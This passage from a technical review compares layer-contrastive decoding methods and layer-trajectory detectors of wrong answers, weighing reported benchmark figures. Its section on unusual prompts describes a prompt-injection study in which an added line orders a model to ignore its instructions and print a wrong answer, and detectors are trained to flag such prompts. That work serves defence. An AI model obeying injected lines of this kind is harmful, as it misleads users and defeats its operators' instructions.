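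With the softmax restored, DoLa still helped LLaMA 7B, but less. MC2 measures the share of probability that goes to the true options when a question has several. It was 0.41 without DoLa, 0.64 with DoLa and the original scoring, and 0.52 with DoLa and the softmax. About half of the apparent gain in MC2 therefore came from the original scoring.

Sakai and colleagues nevertheless report that DoLa raised MC2 from 49.1% to 57.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 48.0% to 56.3% in Mistral 7B. They compared DoLa with three other rules, which choose the layer whose attention pattern is least like the last layer's, most spread out or most concentrated. In these two models, all four rules scored within 0.2 points of one another on every measure.

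If it hardly matters which layer is subtracted, the gain probably comes from something all four methods share. A missing softmax is one candidate, because Sakai and colleagues followed the original evaluation protocol. When early distributions are nearly flat, omitting the softmax would favor longer answers by about the same amount at any layer. In the original LLaMA 7B, however, the choice of layer did matter. Picking the layer with the most concentrated attention, usually between layers 22 and 30, gave an MC2 of 62.8%, compared with 56.5% for DoLa.

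*PruneCD* avoids the flat readings by removing eight intermediate layers and running the rest to get the weaker prediction, so the hidden state still passes through the last layers before the unembedding. This makes the contrast more informative, but the contrast now measures the effect of deleting the eight layers, including any damage the deletion does to later ones.

### SLED and other successors

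SLED, short for "self logits evolution decoding", combines evidence from all the early layers and makes a limited change to the final logits. For each layer l and each of the k most likely tokens, Zhang and colleagues compute

credit(i, l) = max(0, cos(z(l) − z(L), q(l) − e(i)))²

Here z(l) and z(L) are the logits read at layer l and at the final layer, q(l) is the distribution at layer l, and e(i) is the distribution that gives token i a probability of 1. If i is the right next token, q(l) − e(i) is the gradient of the loss at layer l. A high credit means the logits changed between layer l and the final layer much as a training step toward token i would change them.

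The sign of the cosine has a simpler meaning. Multiplying out its numerator gives

(rise in the logit of i) − (average rise, weighted by q(l))

A token therefore gets credit only if its logit rises by more than the average for the tokens that layer l favors. Adding the credits over the layers and dividing by their total gives a new distribution m, which SLED uses to adjust the final logits:

new logit of i = old logit − r (p(i) − m(i))

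where p is the final distribution and r sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose m gives "Olympia" 0.7 and "Seattle" 0.3 in the earlier example, and r is 2. The logit of "Olympia" rises by 0.6, that of "Seattle" falls by 0.3, and "Olympia" takes the lead by about 2.2 to 1. Since p and m both lie between 0 and 1, no logit among the k tokens moves by more than r. DoLa's ratios have no such limit.

Zhang and colleagues report that SLED outperforms DoLa on most tests. On FACTOR, SLED raised Llama 3 8B-Instruct's accuracy from 59.5% to 67.2%, while DoLa raised it to 61.1%. On TruthfulQA questions with one correct option, SLED raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.2% and DoLa lowered it to 35.9%. But on grade-school mathematics, SLED improved the six Llama 2 models by no more than one point.

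The settings also affect the comparison with DoLa. Most of the reasoning tests used no repetition penalty, and in that setting SLED scored slightly higher than DoLa on StrategyQA with Llama 2 13B, at 66.8% to 65.6%. With the penalty that Chuang and colleagues used, DoLa scored 67.2% and SLED only 60.9%. SLED did best with a very small penalty, at 69.4%.

In a later article, *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report gains of up to 16% on newer models, including Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. In one example, someone buys six toys at 10 tokens each with a 10% discount. After "6 x 10", the model tends to write "=" and leave out the discount, whereas SLED favors another "x". Rashtchian and Juan explain that many intermediate layers already predict "x", and describe SLED as a weighted average of the layers' distributions.

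This explanation doesn't match the formula. If "x" led in the intermediate layers and later layers raised "=" above it, the contrast would favor "=". SLED favors "x" only if the logit of "x" rises by more than the weighted average, which can happen while "=" still ends up ahead. Averaging the layers' distributions would favor the intermediate predictions, whereas the published formula favors the late change, so the two would have opposite effects when a late layer replaces a right answer.

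Other successors differ mainly in how they use the changes in prediction across layers. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a linear regression to logits across the layers and reports gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA and 7.3% on grade-school mathematics. *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the last layer may not be fully "mature", so it extrapolates the prediction beyond that layer before contrasting it with a lower one. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) reweights the final distribution according to how each candidate token's probability changes across the layers. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, also lists Dynamic Focus Decoding, which adjusts decoding according to how much the layers' distributions differ.

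Extrapolation depends most directly on the last layers moving the prediction toward the truth. Continuing in the same direction should help if they do, but it should make the error worse if they move the prediction toward a common misconception.

### Later tests on other models

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DoLa greatly reduced accuracy in several cases. The Llama 2 70B base model fell from 56.3% to 43.4% on mathematics, and Gemma 7B fell from 60.4% to 36.1% on FACTOR. However, they let DoLa select from all the earlier layers, while the original method restricts the selection to one range because a larger set of candidates often works worse.

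Sakai and colleagues found the opposite on Gemma 7B, where DoLa raised FACTOR accuracy on Wikipedia passages from 60.5% to 63.3%. They had excluded the embedding from the candidate early layers. Gemma uses the same weights for its embedding and its unembedding, so decoding the embedding mostly returns the current token. Excluding it probably accounts for some of the disagreement, but isn't always enough to make DoLa help. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, DoLa with the same exclusion lowered accuracy from 52.4% to 40.4% on Wikipedia passages and from 67.7% to 46.5% on news.

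Results for instruction-tuned models also conflict. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) tested DoLa on full-precision and compressed versions of Llama 2 13B-Chat and Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. DoLa improved all three multiple-choice measures for Llama 2 but slightly lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy on questions with one correct option. Written answers scored well for truthfulness and informativeness when judged by GPT-4o.

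*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) found no benefit from DoLa for written answers. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, Llama 3 8B-Instruct gave truthful and informative answers 61.0% of the time with greedy decoding and 58.0–60.0% with seven versions of DoLa. The differences are only two to six questions, so they are weak evidence that DoLa does harm, but they make a gain as large as the original 12 to 17 points unlikely for this model. Prompting the model to reason step by step raised the score to 73.0%.

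Sun reimplemented DoLa because the official code did not support Llama 3. The scores depend on the judge. On all 817 questions, the same greedy answers scored 61.1% with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, 50.6% with a Qwen model and 39.4% with GPT-6 Astra. For another method, in which the model criticizes and revises its answers, changing the judge turned a gain of 3.1 points into a loss of 3.9. Sun used only one judge to score the answers from DoLa and from step-by-step reasoning.

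Layer contrast has also done poorly on confident errors. *The Alignment Paradox* tested 24 versions on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers, aiming to fix errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers. In Mistral 7B, a contrast with layer 20 fixed 11% of the errors but lost 8% of the correct answers, a net gain of only six answers. A contrast with the layer just before the last fixed three errors and lost six correct answers. The right token typically ranked 16th before the contrast and about 20th or lower with the stronger contrasts. DoLa's usual cutoff would have prevented any change if the wrong token's probability was at least 0.95, as it was in the errors the paper tracked across layers.

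The cutoff needs a separate test whenever a program samples tokens at random instead of taking the top one. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) studied contrastive methods for models that process images as well as text. With sampling, the cutoff alone improved results by about 2.5% on a test of whether objects appear in an image, roughly as much as the full contrastive methods. Those methods contrast two runs of a model rather than two layers, but they use the same cutoff as DoLa, so some of DoLa's gains under sampling could also come from excluding unlikely tokens.

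SLED has had less independent testing. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reproduced SLED with help from its original team and searched for new settings for each model. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also suggests that one can't simply reuse the published settings. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests on a sample of FACTOR questions, raising r from 2 to 10 lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 68.0% to 50.0% when the method adjusted the top ten tokens.

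### When late layers add the error

DoLa treats a late rise in probability as a sign that a token is factual. On prompts with wrong labels, Halawi and colleagues found that late layers can lower accuracy and that late attention heads copy the wrong labels. Both can be true because the effect of late layers depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured the loss at each layer of Llama 2 models on 200 true claims from FACTOR and found that the last layer had the lowest average loss, but this doesn't rule out harm from late layers on misleading prompts.

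Contrasting layers cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose a prompt with swapped labels includes a hostile film review to classify, so the correct label is "Negative". A middle layer gives "Negative" 0.55 and "Positive" 0.45, and the last layer gives them 0.40 and 0.60. The ratios of last-layer to middle-layer probability are 0.73 for "Negative" and 1.33 for "Positive", so DoLa would raise the probability of the wrong answer from 0.60 to 0.65. DoLa could also introduce an error. If the last layer instead gave "Negative" 0.52 and "Positive" 0.48, the ratios would be 0.95 and 1.07, and DoLa would make the wrong label more probable than the correct one.

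SLED would have the same problem, because it raises the scores of tokens whose logits rise more than average. Its limit on the size of the adjustment would reduce the damage, but the adjustment would still go in the wrong direction.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives evidence of harmful late rises on a different kind of prompt, which instructs a 28-layer model not to use a particular word. It tracked that word's probability with the logit lens. The probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model avoided the word, but kept rising to the last layer when the model used it. In those failures, contrasting a middle layer with the last would probably favor the forbidden word. Contrasting two runs of a multimodal model can also strengthen errors. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) measures how often this further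 raises the probability of a hallucinated "Yes".

None of this tests DoLa directly on misleading examples. Chuang and colleagues evaluated it mainly on factual questions and reasoning problems, without deliberately mislabeled examples in the prompt. To settle this, researchers could run DoLa and SLED on Halawi and colleagues' prompts, with candidate layers on both sides of the critical layer, and count how often each method makes the copied label more likely. They could then repeat the test with the false induction heads removed to see whether those heads cause the harm. Each method would also have to improve the same model's answers to ordinary factual questions. Otherwise, a bad result could mean that the method doesn't work on that model at all, rather than that it amplifies late errors.

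## Using changes across layers to detect wrong answers

A detector uses a model's intermediate predictions to estimate whether its answer is right, rather than to change the answer as layer contrast does. The hypothesis is that two answers with the same final confidence can differ in reliability if one formed gradually and the other appeared only in the last few layers. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) propose this in *MICE for CATs* for models that call software tools. They would trust an answer more if the second half of the layers slowly refined it, because a drastic late change could mean that the model can't pinpoint the right call.

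Suppose a model with eight layers gives two answers, A and B, each with a final probability of 0.70. A lens gives these invented ranks for the token that the model finally outputs:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 900 | 250 | 60 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer B | 900 | 1,200 | 700 | 850 | 400 | 300 | 40 | 1 |

The final probability can't separate A from B. If the hypothesis is right, B is more likely to be wrong.

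### Turning a trajectory into one score

Rathi (2026), in *LayerLens*, a master's project at the University at Buffalo, summarizes a token's ranks with three features:

entry speed = (L − first layer in the top 100) / L

persistence = number of layers in the top 10 / L

monotonicity = share of steps between layers in which the rank improves

Entry speed and persistence are both 0.625 for A and 0.125 for B. Monotonicity is 5/7 for both, because a token that already ranks first can't rise any further. The three features then give an uncertainty score:

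uncertainty = 1 − (α × monotonicity + β × entry speed + γ × persistence)

Equal weights of one third need no training and give A a score of 0.35 and B a score of 0.68. With a set of labeled answers, one can instead fit the weights by logistic regression or train a more flexible classifier on the features.

Other scores use the whole distribution. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) adds up the entropy over all layers and records the layer where entropy drops most. *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (2024) uses agreement between layers as a sign of confidence. In the example, three of the eight layers rank A's final token first, but only one ranks B's final token first. Agreement can also come from bias. On one reasoning test, the second-to-last layer of Llama 2 7B gave "True" a probability above 90% regardless of the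 prompt, so the method first rebalances each layer's readings across the possible answers.

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) deals with such defaults differently, by measuring how much the question helps to predict the answer:

score = Σ [log p_l(answer given the question) − log p_l(answer without it)]

The sum runs over a chosen set of layers. If a lens doubles the probability of "True" on every text, the two terms rise equally and the bias cancels.

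### Scoring the detector

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

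AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their calibration. Given random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 still rates the wrong answer as more likely to be correct in one pair out of five.

### A detector that needs the right token

Rathi tested LayerLens on 32,453 tokens of news, scientific abstracts, children's stories and social media posts, mainly with Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers. The trajectory score had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the final probability.

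This comparison supports trajectories much less than it appears to. LayerLens tracks the rank of the true next token, which is unavailable during generation, so its features contain part of the label. If the true token never enters the top ten, its persistence is zero and the model's prediction must be wrong. The true token's rank at the last layer alone would give an AUROC of 1, because the prediction is an exact match only when that rank is 1. Rathi also fitted the weights on the full corpus, leaving no unseen text for testing. Even with these advantages, the trajectory score did far worse than final probability when the final probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, with an AUROC of 0.601 against 0.837.

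When the true token rose sharply only in the last quarter of the layers, the model's prediction was wrong 86.1% of the time, even though the scoring accepted synonyms. This seems to support the hypothesis directly, but the final output already contained a sign of these errors. These tokens had an average final probability of 0.035, compared with 0.166 for tokens that rose early and smoothly.

The kind of word could also explain some of the pattern. Conjunctions settled at layer 22 on average and proper nouns at layer 28. For verbs, the top prediction failed to match the text at any layer 81% of the time, compared with 33% for determiners such as "the". A detector could do fairly well here just by telling verbs from determiners. A failed match also isn't necessarily a mistake. If the text is "the band performed in Paris" and the model predicts "played" instead of "performed", the prediction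 doesn't make the sentence false.

### Deciding whether to run a tool call

Subramani and colleagues used only information available when the model answers. They had three Llama 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters write calls to 50 software tools. At each layer before the last, they took the top token at every position, which gave a rough draft of the call. They compared each draft with the finished call using BERTScore, which measures similarity using a separate language model. They trained a classifier on 1,500 labeled calls to estimate the chance that a call was right. Its inputs were these similarities and the model's raw confidence, which is the product of the probabilities of the call's tokens.

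Two of the baselines recalibrated the raw confidence on the same labeled calls. For Llama 3 8B, the smoothed expected calibration error was 0.184 for the raw confidence, 0.041 and 0.039 for the recalibrated versions, and 0.040 for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Using the intermediate layers thus didn't improve calibration over recalibrating the raw confidence.

They did help to decide which calls to run. Suppose a correct call earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and not running the call earns nothing. Running it pays on average if the chance p that it is right satisfies

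p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with c = 9, which might suit a command that deletes files, it is 0.9. At c = 1, the random forest scored 0.100 points per request with Llama 3 8B, while the recalibrated baselines scored 0.033 and 0.027. At c = 9, it scored 0.024 and the baselines scored 0. When the penalty for mistakes was small, all the methods did about equally well.

The gain from using the layers depends on the setting. Raw confidence was the most important feature, and a logistic regression that used it alone did about as well as one that also used the layers. When Subramani and colleagues left one tool at a time out of the training data, the advantage over the baselines disappeared, although the baselines still had data from every tool. They also counted a call as correct only if it exactly matched a reference call, so a call that would have worked equally well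 could count as an error.

### Answers to factual questions

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, used a random forest to predict whether a model's answers to factual questions were true, or at least matched the accepted answers. Its inputs were four logit lens features from every layer: the entropy, the output token's rank and negative log probability, and whether that token belonged to the smallest set of tokens covering a given share of the probability. The table gives the AUROC for four of their six models. "Stated" is the confidence the model gave when asked about its own answer, and "hidden state" is a classifier trained on the best single layer at the first output token.

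| Test and method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, stated | 0.783 | 0.537 | 0.592 | 0.736 |
| TriviaQA, lens | 0.790 | 0.835 | 0.747 | 0.826 |
| TriviaQA, hidden state | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.616 | 0.774 |
| MMLU, stated | 0.590 | 0.560 | 0.557 | 0.562 |
| MMLU, lens | 0.798 | 0.767 | 0.843 | 0.939 |
| MMLU, hidden state | 0.740 | 0.576 | 0.736 | 0.728 |

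In every model, lens features from all layers except the last gave a higher AUROC than features from the last layer alone. This is the most important comparison for the hypothesis. Outperforming stated confidence is less convincing evidence because stated confidence is a weak baseline in most models. However, the most important individual features were the entropy and the output token's probability at the last layer.

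A classifier can also benefit from the earlier layers without using any change between them. For example, if questions about obscure people produce slightly higher entropy at every layer, a classifier could estimate their difficulty better from thirty noisy measurements than from one, even if right and wrong answers formed in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that single early layers predicted correctness about as well as late ones, which fits this explanation.

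They also tested whether internal signals can show if a passage in the prompt is helpful. A passage with false answers lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 71% to 36%, so a warning would be useful. Their score rises the more the output resembles the parts of the passage that get the most attention, and falls the more the MLPs change the lens readings. It was higher for the correct passage than for the false one in 79% of cases on average, while the model's stated confidence was higher in only about 20%. Stated confidence does badly partly because ties count as failures, and a model may well give "100" for both passages. The score is only partly a trajectory measure, since it also needs the attention weights.

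### Entropy at every layer

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used only entropy, but measured it at each layer's attention output, MLP output and hidden state. A small neural network trained on these measurements had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.94 across three models and four sets of questions. The average entropy of the final predictions, an untrained baseline, reached only 0.59 to 0.74. A probe trained on hidden states reached 0.70 to 0.83 and scored highest in one of the 12 combinations of model and question set.

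The gap over final entropy reflects both the use of more layers and training on labeled data. Logistic regression, a simpler classifier, had an average AUROC of 0.814 with the hidden state's entropies and 0.878 with all three kinds of entropy. Yang and colleagues also trained on one set of questions and tested on another, and the average AUROC was still 0.848. This is the best evidence here that a layer-based detector can work on new questions.

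The detector's results may not carry over to a model's own mistakes. The detector reads a question together with a supplied answer, and at least some of the wrong answers came with the datasets. The model may assign low probability at many layers to a wrong answer that someone else wrote, but the wrong answers it generates are ones to which it assigned high probability.

Yang and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each layer's prediction and the last layer's, which DoLa uses to choose a layer. The divergence did worse than the entropies on all four sets of questions, although it seems closest to the original hypothesis. Adding it to the entropies changed the AUROC by less than 0.001 on average.

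### Choosing among several answers

*CHAIR* (Sun, 2025) trains a classifier to pick the true answer from a list. For each candidate, it adds up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens at each layer, then gives the classifier the last value, mean, maximum, minimum, spread and slope of these sums across layers. On TruthfulQA, this raised Llama 3 8B-Instruct's accuracy from 41% to 51% and Mistral 7B's from 48% to 53%. On MMLU, the gains were 3 points for Llama and 1 point for Mistral with no examples in the prompt, and there was no gain with one example. A classifier trained on MMLU raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 9 points, but one trained on TruthfulQA raised its accuracy on MMLU by only 2.

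Part of the gain may come from correcting for length. The baseline adds log probabilities, so it penalizes long answers. In the lower layers the readings are nearly uniform, and each token lowers the sum by about the same amount, so the curve's minimum is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. CHAIR divides by the range of the six features, which makes the final score close to a per-token average. MMLU's answers are single letters, so length can't matter, and the gain there was smaller. Sun reports one question on which true answers rose about 1.5 times as fast as false ones even per token, but a baseline that averages the log probabilities would be a better check.

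### Wrong answers that look settled

If late changes are a warning sign, wrong answers should settle later than right ones. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) tested this with the tuned lens on multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets, some of them in several versions. In all five models, the probability of the chosen letter jumped at about the same layer whether the answer was right or wrong. Prediction depth, the layer after which the top answer stops changing, correlated positively with being wrong in 81 of 85 combinations of model and test. But the correlation was below 0.3 in 58 of them and never reached 0.5.

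After the jump, the probability curves for wrong answers were lower on average than those for right answers, and this gap persisted to the output. A detector that uses the whole curve can make use of this difference, but the final probability contains much of the same information.

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, found nearly the reverse of the hypothesis. They tested Llama 2 7B-Chat on facts it stated correctly for some phrasings of a question but not for others. Under the tuned lens, the probability of correct answers tended to jump around layer 20 of 32, while wrong outputs often had some probability from the first layers onward and never jumped. Under the logit lens, the same wrong outputs became visible only in the last two layers, so the choice of lens affects whether these errors count as early guesses or late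 changes.

A linear classifier trained on both kinds of curve recognized wrong outputs with 88% accuracy. Jiang and colleagues don't compare it with the final probability, so we don't know how much the earlier layers help. Nearly half of the errors in a sample of about 200 were irrelevant text or expressions of uncertainty. In one, the model said that a scientist's field was "not clear". "Not" is a common word, and the tuned lens favors common words in early layers, so the classifier may partly be separating ordinary words from names.

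Wrong answers that rank first from an early layer to the output are the hardest for these detectors to catch. Suppose "Seattle" ranks first as the capital of Washington State from layer 3 to the output. Like a well-known fact, it would also have low entropy and high agreement between layers. One could train a detector to flag answers that settle early, as the tuned lens curves for Llama 2 suggest, but it would then raise false alarms on easy questions. Late settling doesn't reliably indicate a wrong answer either. Chen and colleagues linked it to higher accuracy and treat it as a sign of extra computation.

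### Detecting unusual prompts

A trajectory might still show that a prompt is unusual. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tests this with prompt injections, in which part of the text tells the model to ignore its instructions. The paper runs Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added line that orders it to print a particular wrong answer. It trains two outlier detectors only on trajectories from normal prompts, using the log probability of each answer option at every layer.

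On five tasks the better detector had an AUROC of at least 0.99. On the other four it ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 with the tuned lens. But a baseline that used only one middle layer did at least as well on eight of the nine tasks. It measured how far the layer's hidden state was from those of normal prompts. On one task the baseline had an AUROC of 1.0, compared with 0.74 for the trajectories. The exception was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, where the trajectories reached 0.81 and the baseline 0.57.

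The attack also worked well on the five easy tasks, cutting accuracy to zero on three of them. A detector can identify injections without determining whether an answer is true, so it wouldn't be expected to flag an ordinary mistake on an ordinary prompt.

### Trajectories, hidden states and final logits

The middle-layer baseline has an advantage because a hidden state contains thousands of numbers, while a trajectory contains only a few per layer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information is lost between the hidden states and the logits. They asked three models that accept images whether a picture contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere, and trained linear probes to recover other facts about the picture. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes. The trajectory consists of the tuned lens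 logits for "Yes" and "No" at every layer, and the third row uses the same number of logits, all from the last layer.

| Information given to the probe | Object's color (accuracy) | Object's size (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Trajectory of two tokens | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Same number of final logits | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
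| Two final logits | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Guessing | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The trajectory is far more informative about the picture than the final logits of "Yes" and "No", but a larger set of final logits is about as informative as the trajectory, and better for color. Fedzechkina and colleagues didn't test whether the models' answers were right. If the same holds for correctness, a trajectory could detect wrong answers better than the final probability of one token even if the earlier layers aren't needed, because the rest of the final distribution might work just as well. To test this, researchers would need to train two classifiers on the same labeled answers, one using a trajectory and the other using equally many final logits, and compare them on questions from a new dataset where the answers have similar final confidence.
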